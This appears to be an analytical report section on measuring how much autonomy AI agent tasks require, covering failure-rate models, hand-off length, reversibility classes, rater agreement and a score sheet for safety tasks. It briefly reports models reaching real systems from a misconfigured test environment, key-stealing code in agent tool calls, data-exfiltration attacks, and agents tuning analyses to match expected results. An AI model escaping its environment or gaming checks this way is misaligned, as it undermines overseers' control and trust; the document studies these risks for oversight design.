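The constant-failure and logistic curves are close for short tasks but far apart for long ones, where data are scarce. Ord plotted both against the results of six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fit about equally well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15 minutes. METR later tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting. A more flexible family that includes the constant-failure model as a special case predicted the results about as well as the logistic curve.

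People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The contractors succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply success rates of 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two predictions because he halves the success rate when the time doubles instead of squaring it. The corrected figures strengthen his point. He suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern could come from mixing people of different abilities. The pay scheme is another possible cause, since it gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to another task.

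### Recovering from mistakes

A mistake doesn't have to ruin a task if the agent notices it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and later repairs it with probability r. The probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

With a 1% error rate per step (e = 1%), an agent's chance of success over 100 steps is 37% if it repairs none of its mistakes, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Multiplying the reliability of individual steps can therefore give a forecast that is far too pessimistic, especially if the work has checkpoints that reveal mistakes.

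Ord takes the fit of the constant-failure model as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The formula above weakens that inference, because an agent that recovers at a steady rate also has a constant failure rate, only a lower one. The curve would change shape only if mistakes became easier or harder to repair as the work went on, for example because more work had been built on an early mistake. Transcripts are more direct evidence. Of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model that Kwa and colleagues examined, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a later model.

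The success curve can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in 2026 and concluded that failure rates decline during a task. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success is then 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% at two. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall with length because most of the long tasks that succeed are the easier ones.

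Zhao uses repeated attempts at the same task to separate these possibilities. If every task has a constant failure rate, and long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard ones as short tasks, then two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. In both cases, the agent must work for two hours without failing. In Zhao's estimates for the strongest models, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed about as often as one attempt at a task of 1.3 to 1.4 hours. Failure rates may therefore rise during a task, perhaps because mistakes compound.

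But human time may be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are similar in length, so something else must account for most of the difference. Zhao points out that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could settle the question. The analysis also rests on assumptions the data can't confirm. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the pattern wasn't statistically clear for any of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts.

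The constant-failure model is still useful as a warning about long chains of steps in which nobody can fix a mistake, but it poorly predicts whether an agent will complete a particular task.

### Long work and indivisible work

Some long tasks don't need the same worker from start to finish. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

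The formula q^n doesn't distinguish dependent steps from unrelated problems. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 of either without a mistake. But a supervisor can correct a wrong answer to one unrelated problem without touching the others, while an early mistake in a chain may make much of the later work useless.

In discussions of AI forecasts, people have proposed testing how divisible a task is by finding the smallest T for which a large supply of people could finish it if each worked on it for only T hours. Each worker would have the files and notes that earlier workers left. This T can be called the task's hand-off length.

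Suppose an engineer would need a year to rewrite a large program in another language, and the original program and a thorough test suite are available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that case and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke, so the hand-off length might be only a few days. A search for security flaws also divides well, since people can look in different places and others can follow up the promising leads. Developing a new theory of how models come to deceive would probably be much harder to hand over, because much of what a researcher learns in the first months is a sense of which ideas won't work, which is difficult to write down.

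Hand-off length is a better measure of required autonomy than total time. At every hand-off, the files must contain everything the next worker needs, so a supervisor can read them, correct them or stop the work. A year-long task with a hand-off length of two days requires only about two days of independent work at a time. A company could give such a task to an AI system that has no memory of its own and restarts every two days.

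The test is meaningful only under three conditions. The time limit has to apply to everyone, including whoever divides up the work. If a manager stays for the whole year to plan each shift, the task still needs someone who can keep track of it for a year. The test should also limit total labour, for example to a hundred times what one person would need, because an unlimited crowd could solve some problems by trying every possible answer. Finally, the standard of success has to cover everything that matters. A relay of newcomers working from a test suite would probably make many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover and leave code that is hard to maintain.

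Hand-off length also depends on the available tests and notes, so a better test suite can shorten it. A language model can read hundreds of pages of notes in seconds, so it may be able to work in shorter shifts than a person could, as long as the important information is written down.

Measuring hand-off length directly would take a lot of labour. Suppose a researcher wants to test a 20-hour task with shifts of one, two, four and eight hours, using five relays of people for each shift length. If each relay may use up to ten times the normal labour, the experiment could take 4,000 hours, more than all the timed attempts in the original time-horizon study combined. For most tasks, a team will have to rely on an estimate from someone who knows the work, such as how long a competent replacement would need to start making useful progress.

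### Autonomy scales for systems

Several published autonomy scales score AI systems rather than tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes inspecting an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the agent, and scoring it for impact and oversight. Nobody has to run the agent, which reduces the cost and risk of an assessment. The paper demonstrates the approach on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Code inspection can show how an agent is set up, but not how much independent action a particular task needs. An agent with broad permissions would get the same score whether its next task was to rename a file or to run a month of experiments. The five levels that Feng and colleagues describe have the same limitation, since they grade the user's role in working with an agent.

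Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, come closer to scoring the task. They take records of agents at work and use a procedure that groups low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a presentation. The number of steps at the finest level is the task's complexity. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity k at which its success rate SR(k) reaches a chosen threshold H:

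autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

They prefer counting steps to measuring human time, which also varies with people's ability, or counting raw actions, which depends on the commands available to the agent. To check the measure, they had a language model compare descriptions of tasks at neighbouring levels. In 82.6% of comparisons, the model rated the higher-level task as more complex.

The definition can give odd results if success doesn't always fall as complexity rises. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-step tasks, 60% of two-step tasks and 85% of three-step tasks would have an autonomy of 3, even though it falls below the threshold at two steps. Someone deciding which tasks are safe to hand over would need the success rate at each number of steps.

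The resulting autonomy level still describes the agent, because a better model can raise it without any change in the work. The complexity score describes the task, and a safety team could use it separately. But it is based on what an agent did, so a detour by the agent could make the same task look longer. Wang and colleagues also leave out how the steps depend on one another, because they consider this hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions. Ten unrelated errands and a chain of ten dependent repairs would therefore get the same score, although ten people could share the errands and one person may have to make all the repairs.

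## Required autonomy as reversibility of actions

TinyFish, a technology company, argues in its newsletter that how independently an agent works is a poor indicator of how far a mistake can spread before someone stops it. It compares a coding agent with a purchasing agent. The coding agent can rewrite forty files in an hour without affecting anyone, because its changes stay on a separate branch of the project until a person accepts them. The purchasing agent can finish in four steps, but by then the money has been transferred, which leaves a supervisor less room to correct a mistake.

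The autonomy a task requires depends on whether its steps can be undone, as well as on its length. If every step can be undone, a person can let the system work and review the result afterwards, but someone has to approve any irreversible step in advance or trust the system to get it right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends more evidence and independent review before an action the harder that action is to repair.

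Reviewing afterwards also requires finding the mistake in time. Verification and repair together must take less time than the period in which repair is possible. If a backup is kept for 30 days but a trustworthy verdict on the work takes 90, the backup doesn't help.

Approving every action in advance is rarely practical. At ten seconds per approval, someone would need almost three hours to approve a task with 1,000 actions, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "approve" by reflex. Some systems therefore require approval only for actions that may be irreversible. In the system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling a page never does, while a language model decides whether a click on a button needs it. The user can then be what Feng and colleagues call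 an observer for most of the task and an approver for a few steps.

### Getting back to an earlier state

In classical AI planning, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that preceded it. This definition gives only a yes or a no. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a graded version. They wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

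R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of acting can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ = 0.9 and the best route back takes three steps, the reachability of the earlier state is 0.73. If there is no route back, it is 0.

An obvious measure of damage is 1 − R, the unreachability of the earlier state. But it already takes its maximum value of 1 when an agent breaks one vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of reachability over all possible states:

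relative reachability = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose the only things that can change in a room are three vases, each either intact or broken. The room has eight possible states, and with γ = 1 all eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, so the score is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The score now rises with the amount of damage, but the measure gives a cheap vase the same weight as a priceless one. It also needs a list of states, which nobody could write for a company's computer network.

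The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that don't concern it. In one simulated restaurant, such agents took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

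Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, tried to learn reversibility from experience. They defined an action's K-step reversibility as the highest probability, over all ways of acting, of returning to the earlier state within K steps. Because this is hard to calculate, they trained a classifier to predict which of two observations came first. If a vase is always seen intact before it is seen broken, breaking it is probably irreversible.

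Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the estimate is at least half the true probability of return, given how the agent behaves. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means the agent returns at most 10% of the time, but a high estimate doesn't guarantee that it returns often. A low estimate can also reflect habit, since an agent that always visits the kitchen before the hall may never show that it could go back. They reduce this problem by using agents whose behaviour changes during training and stays somewhat random. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that a fixed time window can miss long routes back, and that a single threshold for "irreversible" works poorly across varied situations. Learning from experience also requires records of irreversible mistakes, which do much less damage in a simulation than in a company's live systems.

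### A practical score

For ordinary work, a team can record three things about each action: the cost of restoring the earlier state, how long that remains possible, and the share of the effects that would remain after the best available repair. Buying a train ticket, for example, might be reversible for $30 until departure, with no other effects remaining.

A team that needs less detail can use broad classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five, each with a suggested rule for AI agents.

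| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | Someone can write the recorded earlier state back | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
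| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

In this scheme, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, whoever is acting already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup by itself meets only the first condition.

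Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi followed an agent's edit with another person's edit to a different paragraph of the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An action can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it.

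TinyFish points out that a repair needs a deadline, a responsible party and a budget. A US credit card issuer has to resolve a dispute over a qualifying billing error within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. But if an agent with permission to buy office chairs orders the wrong ones, there may be no billing error, so this procedure may not apply. Replacing a leaked password takes five minutes, but finding every other system that it opened may take weeks, and often nobody is responsible for doing so.

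Raters can easily disagree about the classes. Sufi reviewed 150 software tools from the project's draft list and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could repair it. This comparison doesn't measure independent agreement, because Sufi is one of the study's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Still, a rater should write down both assumptions next to the score.

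### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest set of reversibility ratings comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had its model Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, so the autonomy scores describe how much autonomy agents exercised, which may be more than their tasks required.

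0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it rated a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound.

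Humans were involved in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their ratings. Few clusters were high in both risk and autonomy. One that scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy involved hiding code that steals access keys inside apparently legitimate software, though Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. Automatic checks of whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored just 2.2 for risk, which seems low if the trades were real, but Anthropic couldn't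 tell whether they were.

The study also measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent act without any approvals rose from roughly 20% to over 40%, and the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Stepping in after something goes wrong is reasonable for code on a branch, where changes are easy to undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

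The data come from one provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so most ratings depend on Claude's judgement. Agents that make many calls per task are overrepresented. Anthropic couldn't reliably link API calls into sessions, so it analysed each call in isolation.

That last limitation makes the 0.8% hard to interpret. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the share of tasks that contain one could be much lower, but the study's data can't show whether it is.

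### From actions to a whole task

The share of a task's actions that are irreversible is a poor score for the task, even when a team knows it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have effects that can be undone exactly. An agent with nine reversible tools and one that permanently deletes archives scores 0.9, whether it deletes one archive or a hundred. The paper's more useful result is that if a user changes a request after an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new version, no later action can satisfy the request in full, however many of the other actions were reversible.

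Suppose an agent has two tasks of 1,000 actions each. In a database clean-up, one action deletes the only copy of some old billing records, and deleting the wrong ones would cost the company $500,000. In a scheduling job, 20 actions send reminders to colleagues, and each mistaken reminder wastes $10 of someone's time. Undoing any of the other actions costs nothing. Each irreversible action has a 1% chance of being wrong.

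The mean and the maximum in the table score each action 1 if it is irreversible and 0 otherwise. The expected unrecoverable loss is

Σ p_i L_i,

where p_i is the probability that action i is wrong and L_i is the loss that would remain after the best available repair, including the cost of that repair.

| Score for the whole task | Database clean-up | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.02 |
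| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Expected unrecoverable loss | $5,000 | $2 |

The mean makes the scheduling job look 20 times worse, although its expected loss is 2,500 times smaller. An agent could also halve its mean score by reading another 1,000 files it didn't need. The maximum avoids both problems but can't distinguish the two tasks, just as unreachability can't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. The maximum may still be good enough for deciding when to ask for approval, and Waghmare and Sufi likewise classify an action by its most serious effect.

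Expected loss gives the most sensible ranking, but the probabilities p_i depend on which system does the work, so expected loss isn't a property of the task alone. A task profile should instead list the irreversible actions and the possible loss from each. The team can fill in the probabilities once it has chosen a system.

An expected loss of $5,000 can also hide how bad the worst case is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) looks at the worst outcomes of whole runs instead. In the database example, 99% of runs lose nothing, so the 95th-percentile loss is zero, but the worst 5% of runs lose an average of $100,000. A company that could survive many losses of $5,000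 but not one of $500,000 should pay attention to the $100,000 average and to the $500,000 loss itself.

Adding up losses action by action still misses harm that comes from combining actions. Neither reading a private file nor opening a web page changes anything, but an agent that does both may leak the file's contents through the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call capable of sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs of 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. On 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All the extra detections came from treating web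 reading as a possible leak, so the result shows the value of that assumption for these attacks, not a general success rate.

### The same action in different environments

Deleting a thousand customer records can be a disaster or a harmless rehearsal, depending on where the agent does it.

| Environment | Cost of restoring | Time window | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database, no backup | Restoration is impossible | None | The whole loss |
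| Live database, nightly backups kept for 30 days | An hour of an engineer's time | 30 days | Up to a day of changes made before the deletion |
| Staging copy, a duplicate for trying out changes | A few minutes to make a new copy | As long as the original exists | Nothing |

A staging copy confines the irreversible part of the task to one step, applying the changes to the live database, which a person can approve after seeing the result on the copy. The original task is still irreversible, because someone has to take that step. If the aim is only to find out whether an agent would delete the wrong records, a simulation is enough, and the changes never have to be applied. METR's task data include a related factor, whether an environment can be easily reset. Resets also make some long tasks easier to check.

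Tools can let a team undo more of an agent's actions. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both an agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt. Such tools restore files and running programs inside the environment, but they can't take back a message the agent has already sent outside it.

An action's reversibility can also depend on small differences between environments. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered it from an editor with formatting. "Close the tab" therefore has no single reversibility score. Settings matter too. By default, GitHub's cloud coding agent can't merge its own changes into a project, but TinyFish notes that administrators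 can remove such restrictions. A score based on the default would then be out of date.

All these scores depend on the model's actions staying inside the environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems from a misconfigured test environment. The cases came from more than 141,000 test runs, according to TinyFish.

### Hard cases

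Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, deliberately sending content to an outsider is irreversible even if someone can delete the stored message. Knowing what the email contains resolves much of this disagreement. A correction can repair a wrong meeting time almost completely if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's medical history to a stranger. A delay before sending also helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel certain actions, though this only works if the user is watching.

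Retracting a published finding that is false can repair some of the harm. If 10,000 people read the finding and 7,000 of them see the retraction, the other 3,000 still believe the mistake, and some may have built on it. Retracting a finding that is true but dangerous, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, achieves very little, because the method still works for everyone who read it. A rater should therefore score the risk of being wrong separately from the risk of disclosing something harmful.

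Sending a query is irreversible if the team can't get more queries. Zhai and colleagues class reading from a database as an action that needs no undoing, and they leave out spent time and computation as sunk costs, which is reasonable if a team can cheaply buy more. But suppose another company lets a safety team send exactly 500 queries to its unreleased model. One wasted query uses up 0.2% of the total, while a faulty script that sends all 500 ends the experiment. If the script has to stop for review after every 20 queries, a single fault can waste at most 4%, even though each query is still irreversible.

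Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) can't be fully reversed after the first outside download, which may come within seconds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and deleting the download page doesn't remove copies that other people have made. If the company later discovers that the model gives dangerous advice, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Keeping the weights private for another month is usually much easier to reverse, since the company can still release them afterwards. An AI system could prepare a release under ordinary supervision, but a person should approve the release before it happens.

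## Scoring sets of tasks with rubrics

A team sorting two hundred tasks can't time reviewers or list every irreversible action for each one. It will usually have raters read a description of each task and score it with a rubric, a set of written rules describing each level of a scale. A rubric for the human labour in verification might look like this.

| Level | Human labour needed for a verdict | Anchor example |
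|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A program checks a completed Sudoku grid |
| 1 | Up to 10 minutes | A maintainer reviews a small code change |
| 2 | 10 minutes to 2 hours | An analyst reruns a short calculation and compares the results |
| 3 | 2 hours to 2 days | An expert reviews a research paper |
| 4 | More than 2 days | A panel examines the argument that a model is safe to release |

If the rubric only asked for a score from 0 to 4, one rater could give a task a 2 and another could give it a 3. The descriptions reduce this problem, and the anchor examples, which ADeLe's rubrics also use, help with tasks that the descriptions don't clearly cover. The anchors should come from the kind of work the raters will score, because a school arithmetic problem is little help in scoring a safety experiment.

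A rubric can also have raters give a reason before each score. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) requires two or three sentences of justification first. Its raters are language models, which write from beginning to end, so a reason can influence the score only if it comes before it. The models must also predict which property will score lowest, and a wrong prediction may mean that the reasoning is inconsistent. When human raters disagree, their written reasons often show that they were imagining different tasks.

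### Measuring agreement between raters

The share of tasks on which raters agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 tasks contains an irreversible step. Both say no for 85 tasks and yes for 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90% of the tasks, but each rater says no for 90 tasks, so two raters answering at random in these proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the tasks.

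Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a team that wants to find the irreversible tasks, this figure is more informative than the raw agreement of 0.90, because each rater flagged ten tasks and only five tasks were on both lists.

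For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + rater variance + leftover variance).

Suppose one rater gives three tasks scores of 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. The second rater is always two points higher, but the ordinary correlation ignores constant differences, so it is 1. The task averages are 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 4, and the rater averages are 4 and 6, with a variance of 2. There is no residual variance, so the ICC is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. The constant difference doesn't affect how the tasks are ranked, but it matters if the team delegates every task that scores at least 5, because the first rater would delegate one task and the second would delegate two.

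Averaging the scores of several raters reduces random error. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.3, an average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.81. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

### An early rubric for machine learning

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored work for its "suitability for machine learning" using a rubric of 23 statements, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An earlier version, in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *What can machine learning do?*, had 21 items.

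Raters on a crowdsourcing platform scored 2,069 work activities that many occupations share, and the researchers then linked these scores to 18,156 more specific tasks. *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a set of slides on the project, reports ten raters per activity. Scoring the activities took about 476,000 answers, while scoring every task would have taken more than 4 million. However, tasks linked to the same activity get the same score even if they are much harder in one occupation than in another.

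Occupations scored between 2.78, for massage therapists, and 3.90, for concierges. The scores are based on average ratings across 23 statements, so one serious obstacle has little effect. If a task's rating on one statement falls from 5 to 1, its average falls by only 0.17, about half the standard deviation of the task scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried logical combinations of the ratings in a companion paper.

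The rubric was based on what machine learning could do at the time, and its creators expected it to need updating. The scores therefore partly reflect the technology of 2018, and a task's score could change even if the work stayed the same.

### Eight dimensions of training feasibility

Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask a similar question about newer systems, namely how feasible it is to build an environment in which a language model could learn a task by reinforcement learning. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET and first tested whether each task can be done mainly by digital means. About 44% of the tasks failed and received a score of zero. The rest received scores from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

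| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can give a definite verdict |
| Ease of simulating the environment | The task needs live markets or people with real stakes | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit | All the information is available in digital form |
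| Variability and knowledge breadth | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure |
| Sequential depth | The task takes dozens of decisions that depend on one another | The task takes one step |
| Feedback | Signals are rare, late and general | Signals are immediate and cover each step |
| Tool access | The work needs complex graphical software | The work is text, code or machine commands |
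| Tangibility of the output | The quality lies in a process or relationship | The result is a self-contained product |

The final index averages the eight scores and rescales them from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (average score − 1) / 9.

Three dimensions (verification, feedback and tangibility) are about checkability, and sequential depth is close to sequence length. None of them measures reversibility. This omission makes sense for training, because an agent can make mistakes in a simulation without harming anyone, but a high score doesn't mean a task is safe to delegate.

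The instructions for the fourth dimension cover both how varied the inputs are and how broad the required expertise is, but the descriptions of its end points mention only variability. Suppose a monthly report always has the same structure and always requires law, pharmacology and statistics. A rater could give it a 10 for its fixed structure or a much lower score for its breadth. Even if all raters choose the same interpretation, someone who sees a score of 3 can't tell whether the task is broad or just different every time. Scoring variability and breadth separately would solve this.

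Under the rubric, raters also consider methods that could plausibly exist within five years. This is reasonable for a study of future automation, but it makes each score partly a forecast. Two raters who agree about the work could still score it differently because one expects faster progress.

### How well the models agreed

The main rater was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, repeated the work. Each pair of models agreed on the pass-or-fail test for 94–95% of tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna had a kappa of about 0.90, which means they agreed far more often than chance would predict.

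The correlations between the models' scores for individual tasks ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but these include the tasks that failed the first test and scored zero. About 80% of the variance in Gemini's scores comes from the difference between those zeros and the average of 52 for tasks that passed. Two models that agreed perfectly on the first test but scored the remaining tasks at random would still have a correlation of about 0.8. The reported correlations are therefore weaker evidence of agreement on the eight dimensions than they seem.

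The models also differ in how high they score tasks, which the correlations don't show. Among tasks that passed, GLM-5.3's scores averaged 59.6, compared with about 52 for the other two models. A team using a cut-off of 55 would therefore get quite different lists depending on the model. Agreement on one rubric also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite an earlier replication in which three models applied a different exposure rubric to O*NET tasks and agreed on only 57–73% of the labels.

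The validity of the scores is less clear. Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an earlier measure of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the correlation with the model-rated version of that measure was 0.91. It fell to 0.38 when they included only tasks that passed the first test, and to −0.10 when they also used human ratings for the earlier measure. The two measures assess different things, so a low correlation doesn't show that either is wrong. But the high overall correlation comes largely from both measures giving physical work low scores. The researchers haven't compared their scores with the automation employers have adopted, and name this as a next step.

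### What the checker has to inspect

Raters need to know whether the check covers the output, the process or both before they can score verification cost. Doshi and Moore give an example of each.

| | Output needs no audit | Output needs an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Process needs no audit | Open exchange, such as casual conversation | Verifiable application, such as ideas for a piece of writing |
| Process needs an audit | Process exploration, such as learning how to negotiate | Expert application, such as data analysis |

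Users can judge the result of a verifiable application without knowing how the system produced it. An expert application also requires them to understand the method, which for data analysis takes some statistics and programming.

The matrix doesn't describe any levels between low and high, so it works better as a question for raters than as a scale. The answer also depends on the purpose, since a chart may need no audit for a private brainstorming session but needs both kinds of audit when it is used to argue for releasing a model.

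### A score sheet for six safety tasks

The scores in the illustrative sheet below are rough estimates, and another rater could reasonably give different ones. These estimates assume a strong AI agent of late 2026 and the best checks a well-equipped safety team could use today.

The gap is large if selection would raise the share of good results by more than 20 percentage points, moderate at 5 to 20 points, and small below that. The cost ratio is relative to a competent person doing the task, and length is in human working time. The seven possible domains are programming, machine learning, statistics, experimental design, computer security, the theory of how models come to misbehave, and law and policy. The last column uses Waghmare and Sufi's classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

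| Task | Gap | Cost ratio | Latency | Domains | Length | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known software flaw that has a reproducing test | Large | 0.2 | Minutes | 2 | Hours | R1 |
| Reduce a specified misbehaviour on a fixed measure | Large | 0.1 | Hours | 3 | Weeks | R1 |
| Reproduce a published safety experiment | Moderate | 0.3 | Hours | 3 | Days | R1 |
| Run an open-ended study | Unknown | 0.05 | Weeks | 4 | Months | R4 |
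| Write the argument that a system is safe to deploy | Unknown | 1 | Years | 6 | Months | R4 |
| Choose a research agenda | Unknown | 0.3 | Years | 5 | Weeks | R3 |

For the software patch, a test that triggers the flaw can quickly rule out failed attempts, so the gap is large unless the agent almost always succeeds the first time. The cost ratio is well above zero because a maintainer still has to read the change, which might take 10 minutes for a 50-minute job. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed their tests. The job requires knowledge of programming and computer security. The worst step is restorable as long as the patch stays on a separate branch.

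A reproduction of a published experiment is easier to check because its results can be compared with the published numbers. But an agent that knows those numbers may adjust its analysis until its results match, so a match is weaker evidence than passing a good test. Reading the code and rerunning the main parts takes an estimated one day, compared with three days to do the work. Experimental design doesn't count as a domain here because the original researchers already chose the design.

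The argument for deployment draws on every domain except programming. A reviewer has to reconsider much of the evidence, so checking could take as long as writing. Bowkis and colleagues explain that the gap is unknown because, even if no AI system sabotages the research, the final assessment could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They distinguish this from failing to find any solution, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed. Choosing the most convincing of ten arguments might therefore select the most accurate one or the one with the best-hidden errors. The worst step is R4 because the task here includes the decision to release.

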